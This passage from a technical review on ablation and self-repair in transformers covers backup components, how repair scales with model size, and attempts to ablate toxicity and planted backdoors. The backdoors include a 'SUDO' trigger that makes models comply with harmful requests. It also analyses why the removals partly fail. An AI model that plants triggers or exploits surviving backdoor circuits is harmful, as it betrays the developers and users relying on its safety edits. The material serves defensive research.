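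The dose is a position on their scale from +1 (the normal signal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the opposite signal). If a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, a dose of $\lambda$ sets its activation to

$$m + \lambda(a - m).$$

For example, if the activation is 4 on the true statement and −2 on the false one, the midpoint is 1. On the true statement, doses of +1, 0 and −1 set the activation to 4, 1 and −2. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of about −0.33. Zero ablation therefore removes the signal for the right verdict and adds a weak signal for the wrong one.

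At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution $E$ of a later component. They replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. They then fitted a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core's signal. A component with a negative $\gamma$ contributes more as the signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A component with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and contributes less as the signal weakens.

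Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The components included neurons and directions within heads and MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues selected them because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions do not apply to the rest of the network.

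Two neurons in the Mistral model illustrate the law. The values below are average contributions to the margin, in logits, calculated from the fitted lines.

| Dose to the core | Neuron 8773, layer 31 | Neuron 4907, layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.79 | 0.00 |
| 0 (neutral) | −0.39 | +0.10 |
| −1 (signal for the opposite verdict) | +0.01 | +0.19 |

Neuron 8773 lowers the margin for the right verdict in the intact model. When the core becomes neutral, the neuron's effect halves, which adds 0.40 to the margin even though the neuron still lowers it.

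A component that switches on when the core fails should instead contribute a constant amount as the signal weakens, then contribute more past some threshold. To look for this, Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each component's range, which is good evidence against a sharp switch shared by all prompts.

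The evidence for a straight line in particular is weaker. A slightly curved line predicted the same points better, and responses levelled off at doses beyond −1. The lines also describe averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so in principle a component could switch on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt and still produce a smooth average.

Two further results suggest that the response is a property of the trained network, not an artifact of the intervention. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, so the weights partly predicted the strength of the response, though not its sign. The same components also responded in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

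The evidence comes from tasks with single-token answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that relaxed suppression might explain why refusal partly recovers after researchers ablate a refusal direction, but they did not test this. They also say their results do not rule out components that contribute almost nothing in the intact model and activate only under ablation.

### Standing opposition or recruited backups

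The second neuron in the table shows why the dose law does not settle the dispute. On average, neuron 4907 contributes nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict once the core is neutral. Its negative slope makes it a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but it works as a backup. The law describes how components respond, seemingly gradually, but not whether some of them take over.

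Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 small. They treated two name-movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and gradually swapped in the signal for the other name. Ten heads in later layers could respond. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of them as backups. Copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, which was seven times as steep as the next. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent backup response was the release of a coupling already active in the intact model.

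This conclusion goes further than the result supports. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 copy the correct name much as the name-movers do, so they are among the clearest candidates for substitutes, but their slopes were indistinguishable from zero. With a different reference value for the measurement, all ten heads had reliable slopes, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately. The intervention might explain why the first measurement found no reliable slope for these two heads. Swapping the names changes which name the name-movers copy, but they still copy a name. A head that responds to the absence of any copied name might not respond to the swap but still respond to an ablation. This would fit the finding in *Copy Suppression* that most backups do not depend on the direction for the correct name.

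Standing opposition explains why head 10.7, the late MLP layers and the erasure neurons all suppress less after an ablation. It may also explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed. Under resample ablation, the dose depends on the replacement text, so the amount of opposition released would vary with that text.

But a component that only stops opposing an answer can raise its contribution to zero at most. Reduced opposition therefore cannot explain the heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it, or attention layer 20 in the model of McGrath and colleagues, which added more to the top token's score after the ablation. These components must actively support the answer. Their response may still be gradual, since Gong and colleagues weakened the name-movers in GPT-2 small in steps and the backups responded more strongly at each one. The evidence therefore supports both reduced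 opposition and active support, and the stronger claim that self-repair is only reduced opposition remains unproven.

The studies measure LayerNorm's share of different things, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm's rescaling makes up for possibly 30% of a deleted head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues find that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution, for one strongly responding neuron in each of three models. That maximum comes from a dose of −7, far beyond a full swap. At a full swap, the maximum was 0.6%.

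The interventions also differ in that a deletion usually shortens the stream, while a swap replaces one signal with another and may not shorten it. Ahmad and colleagues say this is why their estimate does not carry over to deletion. Rescaling after a deletion should therefore be closer to what Rushing and Nanda measured, though it repairs a margin much less than it repairs a single logit.

### Why self-repair exists

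Self-repair may be a by-product of parts of the model that serve other purposes. For example, LayerNorm's arithmetic causes the rescaling after an ablation, but LayerNorm was not added to compensate for missing heads. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other apparent repair may also arise because ablation puts the model in states that no real text would produce.

*Copy Suppression* reports that head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident in normal operation, which plausibly helps because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The head might instead have formed to correct earlier layers that copy words too readily. Another theory is that such heads form because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. This cannot fully explain them, because the researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

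Rushing and Nanda's broader explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer updates a draft of the answer in the residual stream to reduce its remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same job. An earlier component adds a signal that a name is needed, the first capable head supplies the name, and the stream then contains a signal that the name has been supplied. If that head is ablated, the signal that a name is needed remains, and a later head can supply it. Repair would follow even though training never rewarded the model for surviving an ablation.

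Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence fits this account. The backup name-movers also copy names on ordinary text while the main circuit is intact. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name-movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. In GPT-2 medium, adding one head's own output to its input made that head contribute less.

Other evidence suggests that iterative inference may describe only some of what a model does. Rushing and Nanda's informal observations suggest that models do not repair heads that track the previous token or induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Some circuits also depend on steps in a fixed order that later layers could not easily repeat.

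There is also direct evidence that layers correct one another in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed what the previous one added. Random vectors of the same size would extremely rarely have a similarity even half as negative. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

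The models learn this pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then grew stronger. MLP layers seem to make most of the correction, which fits the earlier evidence that they erase information.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's output and watched how the next layer responded. The next layer opposed the output roughly in proportion to its strength. When they removed the output completely, the next layer could instead push in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the network. A layer that normally opposes another can therefore partly replace it through the same gradual response, much like neuron 4907 in the Mistral model. The researchers caution that this compensation might have a separate cause, because removing an output completely puts the model in an unnatural state.

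They propose that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. In support, they found that the next layer almost fully cancelled some directions in the previous layer's output and strengthened others. They did not test the proposal directly.

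This correction between adjacent layers cannot explain all self-repair. It was absent from the GPT-2 and Phi families, possibly because of dropout, but GPT-2 small still shows self-repair.

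## How much damage is repaired, and how model size matters

After an ablation, suppression weakens, backups contribute more and the final rescaling shifts the logits. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the damage each response offsets on the name task, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. When half a logit of support for the correct name was removed, the smallest Pythia model tested recovered all of it, and the largest recovered about a quarter.

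### An account of the lost logits

At every token, Gupta and colleagues zero-ablated retrieval heads, which function much like the name-movers in GPT-2 small. They measured the margin between the correct name and the repeated one. Their analysis uses five quantities, all in logits.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deficit, $D$ | The direct contribution to the margin that the ablated heads lose |
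| Suppression release, $R$ | How much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than in the intact model |
| Backup response, $B$ | The net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers |
| Normalisation, $N$ | The remaining change in the margin, which comes from the final rescaling |
| Harm, $H$ | How far the margin actually falls |

The five are related by

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

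"Harm" here means damage to the model's performance on the task. If the task were a harmful behaviour, a developer would want $H$ to be as large as possible. The total repair is $D - H$. Rushing and Nanda used the same measure, but applied it to a single logit instead of a margin.

The equation always balances because $N$ is defined as whatever the other terms leave over. The backup response covers more than the backup components defined earlier, since it also includes retrieval heads that the researchers left in place. Increases in some components can cancel decreases in others.

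In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the margin averages about 4.5 logits. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions, the rest of the model repaired 0.97 logits. The backup response accounted for 0.51 of this and suppression release for 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 XL subtract only 0.41 logits in the intact model, which limits how much their release can restore. Ablating ten heads already released more than three quarters of that amount. The backup response has no such limit, and from twenty ablated heads onward it was at least twice as large as release. In the largest ablations, the average margin stayed positive, although the lost contributions alone would have made it negative. If other behaviours resemble this one, a developer who has to ablate many heads to remove a strong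 behaviour should expect most of the repair to come from components that add support.

### Equal damage in small and large models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits, interpolating between ablations slightly smaller and slightly larger than this. Ablating the same number of heads in every model would not be a fair comparison, because the top ten retrieval heads supply 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another. The Pythia models suit this kind of comparison because they were all trained on the same text in the same order.

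The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits of damage, so its margin ended slightly higher than before the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits of damage remained.

The researchers also ran a stricter test on 2,000 new prompts. They chose which heads to ablate and how strongly beforehand, using other prompts and aiming for a deficit of about 0.8 logits. The last column below is calculated from the deficit and the harm.

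| Pythia model | Deficit | Release | Backup response | Normalisation | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
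| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired all the damage and the three larger ones repaired less than half, with a sharp drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than a steady decline. Gupta and colleagues tested only one trained model of each size, and their error estimates cover variation between prompts, not between training runs. The position of the drop could therefore be peculiar to these models.

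### Why the larger models repair less

Part of the difference comes from suppression. In the intact 410M model, the copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits, a quarter of the margin. In the 12B model they subtract about 0.2 logits, or 5% of the margin, so an ablation can reduce suppression by much less. At the 0.5-logit deficit, this reduction made up for nearly three quarters of the loss in the 410M model and just over a tenth in the 12B model.

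To explain this, Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to the intact models. This method applies the final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the four smaller models, the average margin rose above its final value and then fell back. In the 6.9B and 12B models, it was highest at the output. The researchers suggest that smaller models overshoot and need later suppression, while larger models form the answer more precisely and have less to correct.

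The researchers checked this hypothesis against saved copies of four of the models from different stages of training. Overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together, but the researchers intervened on neither, so this does not show that one causes the other. The overshoot also depends on what the correct name is compared with. When they compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name, the average score peaked at the last layer in every model.

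The hypothesis also does not explain the whole table. The 1B and 1.4B models overshoot too, yet they released almost no suppression after the ablation. They recovered because other attention heads contributed more. The larger models differ from them mainly in this contribution from other heads, which Gupta and colleagues find harder to explain.

The larger models still have backups. The researchers picked out the heads that accounted for 90% of the positive attention response and froze them at their normal output, much as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small. In the 12B model, this increased the harm by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all attention heads was only 0.07. Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised the harm to 1.02 logits, more than the 0.85 that the ablation had removed. Some heads evidently helped preserve the answer while changes elsewhere weakened it.

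The selected set contained one head in the 1B model and 34 in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over more heads may include more opposing changes, which cancel in the total, but they have not tested this. A developer who found a low rate of repair in a large model could therefore not rule out backups, since there may be dozens, each with a modest effect.

To test what the backup heads respond to, they also removed the retrieval heads' output from only the input of selected backups. These backups barely changed or contributed slightly less, whereas they had contributed more after a full ablation. They therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the computation, not only to the missing signal. Copy-suppression heads, however, did suppress less when they lost that direct input.

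### Other model families and other kinds of damage

Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in OPT, an older family of open models. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, suppression release offset less of the loss as the models grew from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest model, the copy-suppression heads suppressed slightly more after the ablation than before. This comparison covers only suppression release, so it does not give the final harm at equal damage.

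A fuller comparison comes from quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and so distorts the affected components without switching them off. Gupta and colleagues reduced the attention weights of selected retrieval heads to 4 bits and calculated what share of the resulting damage reached the output. This share rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest, and from 0.41 to 0.98 in OPT.

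Between these endpoints, the share of quantisation damage repaired varied with model size in Pythia, and two of the models never reached the intended deficit of 0.5 logits. The 410M model fully repaired a half-logit ablation but less than half of the quantisation damage, so a repair rate measured for one kind of intervention may not hold for another.

In a third experiment, the researchers pruned half of the attention heads in each Pythia model. When the removed heads included many of the most important retrieval heads, models of every size repaired some of the damage, but larger models repaired less. When the heads were chosen at random, average repair was close to zero and showed no consistent trend. Pruning this many heads can also remove the ones that would have repaired the damage. All three experiments spared the copy-suppression heads, so repair might be weaker if an intervention damaged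 those too.

### Does the pattern hold more widely?

Unrepaired damage is a problem when someone compresses a model, but it is what a developer wants when removing a harmful behaviour. If the Pythia result applied to harmful behaviours, ablation would work better in larger models. But Gupta and colleagues tested only one retrieval task, with single-token answers and prompts built from 30 templates. Their models had at most 12 billion parameters, and they tested no harmful behaviours.

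On another task, by contrast, ablation did less damage in larger models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measured how much better models predict a block of random tokens the second time they see it, an ability that depends on induction heads. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed 61% of this improvement in GPT-2 small, but only 5% in GPT-2 medium and 4% in GPT-2 large. In Pythia, the loss was 60% at 160 million parameters and 41% at 2.8 billion.

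This conflicts with the equal-damage comparison less directly than it seems to. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large, so the ablation probably removed a smaller part of the larger model's machinery. The study measured harm but not the deficit, so its results cannot separate self-repair from parallel routes. They suggest that larger models can have more spare routes for a behaviour, even if they repair each lost logit less well. Removing a larger group of connected heads, 184 of the 720 in GPT-2 large, eliminated the advantage.

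Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, also zeroed five heads at a time, and their results agree better with the Pythia trend. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, rhyming and swearing. Performance on standard benchmarks fell by up to 60%, and larger models tended to depend more on a few heads.

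The two studies chose their heads differently, which may explain why they disagree. *The Communication Map* picked heads by where they attend, while Bair and colleagues searched for heads whose removal lowers accuracy most. Such a search favours heads whose loss the model cannot compensate for, so its results are weak evidence of how well models repair a typical loss. Accuracy also can't show whether repair was weaker or the ability was concentrated in fewer heads to begin with.

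Differences between model families may matter as much as size. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied groups of heads in vision-language models that promote the answer the model has learned when an image conflicts with it. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was ablated, 85.5% in Qwen-VL 7B and 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B stayed the same whichever single head was ablated. In PaliGemma, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The larger model was more redundant, but the researchers think this is probably because the two models have different architectures.

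Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, also vary widely. Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly individual neurons oppose the right verdict before any ablation, though they did not measure total repair in their four models. In the Qwen model, the margins for a true statement and its false partner summed to 18.8 logits, and one neuron reduced that total by 5.7. In Llama, the total was 7.8, and the neuron they chose as an example reduced it by only 0.1. These models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so size can hardly explain the difference.

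Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other in five model families, and that this pattern persisted across model sizes and after instruction tuning. They did not include Pythia or OPT, and they did not measure how much damage this reversal would repair. There is good evidence that repair falls with model size on one task in Pythia, but nobody has shown that this holds for larger models in general.

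### What partial repair does to behaviour

The effect of a given repair rate on behaviour depends on the margin before the ablation. Suppose a model chooses between a harmful option and one alternative, and the harmful option leads by $m$ logits. If the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, it picks the harmful option with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

In an invented example, a model favours the harmful option by a margin of 2 logits and chooses it 88% of the time. A developer ablates components that contribute 3 logits to that margin. Without repair, the margin would fall to −1 and the probability to 27%. If the model repairs half of the loss, the margin falls to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. At the 32% repair rate measured in Pythia-12B, the probability would be 49%. With full repair, it would stay at 88%.

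The equal-damage comparison changed behaviour very little. Pythia-12B starts with an average margin of 4.3 on the name task, which by the same formula corresponds to choosing the correct name over the repeated one 98.7% of the time. The half-logit ablation lowers this to 98.1%, and without any repair it would have fallen to 97.9%. Removing a behaviour this strong requires a much larger ablation, and the rate of repair may be different at that size.

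Even a low probability may not be enough if users can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts. To reach even that 1%, the developer in the invented example would have to lower the margin from 2 to −4.6, a fall of 6.6 logits. If the model repaired half of every loss, the ablated components would need to have contributed 13.2 logits.

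Real attempts are not always independent. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't help. Rewording the request can change the margin, though, and some wordings may work far better than others. Prompt sets with the same average margin can therefore have different success rates. A margin of −5 on every prompt gives a success rate of 0.7%. If half the prompts have a margin of −8 and half have −2, the average is still −5, but the success rate is 6%, and someone who finds the −2 prompts succeeds with them 12% of the time.

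## Experiments that ablate harmful behaviour

The repair rates measured so far come from harmless tasks, such as choosing between two names. Researchers have also tried to ablate toxic language, backdoors, sycophancy and dangerous medical advice. Some of these behaviours almost disappeared, while others survived in different words. In most experiments, the researchers recorded what the model wrote but not how its remaining components responded, so the results rarely show whether a backup restored a behaviour that survived.

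### Cutting connections to reduce toxic text

In an early experiment, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023, *Circuit Breaking*) tried to make GPT-2 small write less toxic text by cutting connections between its components. Cutting a connection disrupts other behaviour less than ablating a whole component, because a head that helps produce insults may also help with useful tasks. They treated the input, the output, each attention head and each MLP layer as a node, which gave 158 nodes. Connections, or edges, run between every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which gave 11,611 edges.

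The researchers did not test the edges one at a time. They gave each edge a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the weights together by gradient descent. If the component at the start of an edge outputs $v$, the component at the end receives

$$w\,v + (1-w)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is a replacement value, either zero or the first component's average output. An edge with a weight of 1 works normally, and an edge with a weight of 0 is cut. Every weight started at 1, and the model's own parameters stayed fixed. The training minimised

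$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda R,$$

where each $L$ is the model's error in predicting a set of texts, $\alpha$ sets how much the toxic text counts, and $R$ is a penalty meant to keep the number of cuts small. The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from the web. The toxic text came from posts on a 4chan message board that an automatic classifier had rated as highly toxic. At the end, the researchers rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

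This procedure cut 12 edges when the replacement value was zero and 84 when it was the average output. Li and colleagues then prompted the models with toxic posts held back from training, and a second classifier scored the completions from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" below are those for which the original model's completion scored above 0.9.

| Model | Toxicity, all prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Error on ordinary text | Error on ordinary text after a toxic passage | Error on toxic text |
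|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 | 4.954 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 | 5.027 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 | 4.895 |
| Fine-tuned instead | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 | 11.817 |

So few cuts could have an effect because Li and colleagues were looking for places to interrupt the circuit, not for the whole circuit, and a circuit that passes through a few narrow points needs only a few cuts. Adjusting the weights together probably helped too, because the error at each step reflected all the current cuts and the later components' response to them. If a backup made up for one cut, the error on toxic text would stay low, and the training would tend to cut the backup's connections as well. This would only work for backups that respond on the training examples.

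The researchers acknowledge that the cuts reduced toxicity but did not remove it. They define removal as making the model bad at predicting toxic text. The 12 cuts raised the error on such text by only 0.073, which makes a typical toxic token about 7% less likely. The 84 cuts slightly lowered the error, even though they made the model write less toxic text. The drop on the worst prompts may also be exaggerated. Li and colleagues selected these prompts because the original model scored high on them, and if the completions involved random sampling, the same model would probably have scored lower on a second attempt too. The average over all prompts, which fell by 28% with 12 cuts, avoids this problem.

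Fine-tuning the model against toxic text almost eliminated its toxic output, but the model then became much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. The edge cuts hardly affected this ability.

The data do not show why some toxicity remained after the cuts. Li and colleagues did not train the model further, which rules out relearning. Toxic text may have relied on parallel routes that they left in place, or later components may have compensated. They did not measure how later components responded, so they could not tell which of these happened. The penalty on cuts may also have stopped the procedure early. The researchers did not try prompts designed to produce toxic text despite the cuts, or test any language model larger than GPT-2 small. They suggested that the method might work on backdoors.

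### Removing backdoors head by head

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into a developer's fine-tuning data. Planted backdoors are convenient for ablation experiments because the researchers know the trigger and the behaviour appears reliably before ablation. They may also be easier to remove than behaviours that form throughout pretraining.

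In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) planted three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first made the model label sports news as world news. The second made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

To find the heads responsible, they averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts with the trigger. They then ran the model on prompts without the trigger, pasted in one head's average at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became:

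$$\text{score} = P(y' \mid x, \text{head pasted in})^{1/n} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/n},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y'$ is the backdoor response and $n$ is the number of tokens in it. The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses do not score lower merely because they are long. Finally, the researchers zero-ablated the highest-scoring heads and tested the model on prompts with the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of these prompts that still produced the backdoor behaviour.

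| Model and backdoor | No ablation | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

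The paper's abstract says that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces attack success by more than 90%. That is true in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2.

In several cases, little changed until the researchers had ablated at least 16 heads. They conclude that the heads have to act together. The delay is not clear evidence that other heads were compensating, because the researchers did not measure how any other head responded, and the way the models chose tokens could explain it more simply. The models always picked the highest-scoring token, so the response stayed the same until another token scored higher. Ablating each head could have reduced the top token's lead by a similar amount, with no compensation, and the success rate would still have fallen late and suddenly.

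The fixed refusal in Qwen2.5 became more frequent when 32 heads were ablated instead of 16, which could happen if the extra heads included some that suppress it. But in a later replication the rate fell from 94% to 81% over the same range, so the rise may be specific to one trained model.

### Refusals in other words

The test for the fixed refusal counted only the exact phrase "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The replication, an informal project by one person, repeated the experiment for this backdoor on 256 new prompts and also checked what the models wrote when they did not produce the phrase. A language model sorted the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. On a sample of 280 answers, its labels were about 95% accurate, similar to the human's own.

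Ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 lowered attack success from almost 100% to 65% on the exact-phrase test, close to the original result. But about 99% of the answers were still refusals, so the ablation had removed only about 1% of the backdoor. In 58 of the 256 answers, for example, the model had switched to some version of "We are sorry". The ablation worked better in Qwen2.5, where it restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

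Both models also became worse on ordinary prompts without the trigger. They gave more wrong answers and started to refuse harmless requests, so the ablation caused some of the behaviour it was supposed to remove. In Qwen2.5 this began with only two ablated heads. No number of ablated heads weakened the backdoor in either model without also harming normal answers. *Backdoor Attribution* does not report how its ablations affected ordinary prompts.

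The original researchers had a second method, which worked better by their own test. They added up the average outputs of the 32 top-scoring heads and subtracted the resulting vector from the residual stream at one layer. In Llama-2 this lowered the fixed refusal from 100% to 4.7%, and in Qwen2.5 to 25%. The replication measured the share of normal performance that came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{good answers after the intervention}}{\text{good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

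Recovery was 46% in Llama-2, where 30% of the answers were good compared with an expected 66%, and 28% in Qwen2.5. The exact-phrase test also identified the wrong place to intervene. In Llama-2, layer 20 scored best on this test, but 69.5% of the answers there were the same slightly shortened refusal. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 instead gave about ten times as many good answers.

Low recovery can mean either that the backdoor survived or that the intervention damaged the model. The replication also covered only the backdoor for which an exact-phrase test is most misleading. The jailbreak test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so an ablation that made the model refuse more requests of all kinds would appear to fix the jailbreak vulnerability.

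The Llama-2 result is therefore strong evidence that the original test measured the wrong thing. The model also can't have relearned to refuse, because nobody trained it after the ablation. The result doesn't explain why the model went on refusing. The ablated heads may have controlled the wording of the refusal rather than the decision to refuse. One head with an especially strong effect on the fixed refusal was in layer 30 of 32, where a head is more likely to help write a response than to choose it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes this problem in a backdoor that makes a model continue in French. The researchers scored features, which are patterns that a separate network extracts from the model's activations. Some features in late layers scored highly because they helped produce French words, although changing them did not control the backdoor.

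Parallel routes could also explain the result. Yu and Zhou's team planted the backdoors by training small additions to both the attention and the MLP layers, but searched only for attention heads. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) had already found that MLP layers mattered most to the backdoor mechanism. But only attention can carry information from the trigger to the end of the prompt, so some heads must take part. The search may have missed a few of these, especially any whose output has little effect when pasted in alone. Backup heads could be among them, but neither the original study nor the replication looked for any.

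### Choosing all the components at once

Six months later, an overlapping team reported much better results in *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They planted similar backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They treated each output of a weight matrix in the attention and MLP layers as a neuron, and gave each neuron a switch that keeps or removes it. They then trained all the switches together on 100 examples. Because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 provides no useful gradient, they used the straight-through estimator, which calculates updates as if the switch moved smoothly.

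This training aimed to do more than stop one phrase. The ablated model had to answer as before on prompts without the trigger, and to answer prompts with the trigger as if the trigger were absent. A penalty kept the number of removed neurons small.

In Llama-3.1, removing 0.42% of the neurons lowered the success rate of the fixed-refusal backdoor from 100% to 0%. On questions from a different dataset, it fell to 0.4%. On prompts with the trigger, ROUGE, which measures word overlap with reference answers, rose from 2.9 to 52.7, about the same as the 50.1 of the model without a backdoor. Rewording is unlikely to explain the backdoor's lower success rate, because a reworded refusal would overlap with the reference answers as little as the original one. General abilities changed little. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on school mathematics problems and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a broad test of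 knowledge. The clearest decline was on ordinary prompts from the backdoor's own dataset, where ROUGE dropped from 80.2 to 72.1.

Ablation worked best on the fixed refusal in Llama-3.1. Jailbreak backdoors still worked on about 6% of prompts in both models, down from around 90%. A backdoor that made Llama-3.1 mislabel news written in a poetic style still worked on 15% of prompts, and on 30% when the news came from another source.

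The two studies differ in their models, triggers, training and tests, so the gap between their results has several possible causes. One is that *SafeSeek* removed neurons instead of whole heads. *SafeSeek* tested this by repeating its search with heads only, which allows a closer comparison for the fixed refusal.

| | *Backdoor Attribution* | *SafeSeek*, heads only | *SafeSeek*, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
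| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Components removed | 32 heads (3.1%) | about 37 heads (3.6%) | 0.42% of neurons |
| How chosen | ranked one at a time | trained together | trained together |
| Attack success after ablation | 69.5% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| What the answers looked like | about 99% still refusals, in the replication | ROUGE of 63.4 | ROUGE of 52.7 |

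Removing a similar share of heads worked far better when the researchers chose them together, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall. The share removed therefore seems to matter less than how the heads are chosen. Ranking heads one at a time cannot show which ones matter once the others are gone. Training the switches together can, because it tests the whole removal at every step and penalises any backdoor behaviour that remains, whether a backup or a parallel route produced it. This would explain the difference well, but it is an inference, because *SafeSeek* did not measure whether any component contributed more after the others were removed, and the experiments being compared used different models and backdoors.

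Another *SafeSeek* result shows that attack success can be misleading when reported alone. When the researchers trained the switches without the straight-through estimator, attack success again fell to 0%, but this was because the model had stopped working. It scored 0% on the mathematics problems, about 26% on the knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%, and zero on ROUGE.

It is also unclear how much of the backdoor the successful ablation removed. The researchers also trained a second set of switches to find a small circuit that could run the backdoor by itself. In Llama-3.1 this circuit contained 1.7% of the neurons and gave the backdoor response on every prompt with the trigger. The circuit and the cleaned model shared 1.70% of all neurons. If these figures are right, the cleaned model kept almost all of the circuit's neurons, although the researchers treat the small overlap as evidence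 that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities. The ablation may have disabled the backdoor by removing a few parts that it needs, which would leave most of it available to someone who fine-tunes the model later.

### Sycophancy and the ability to correct

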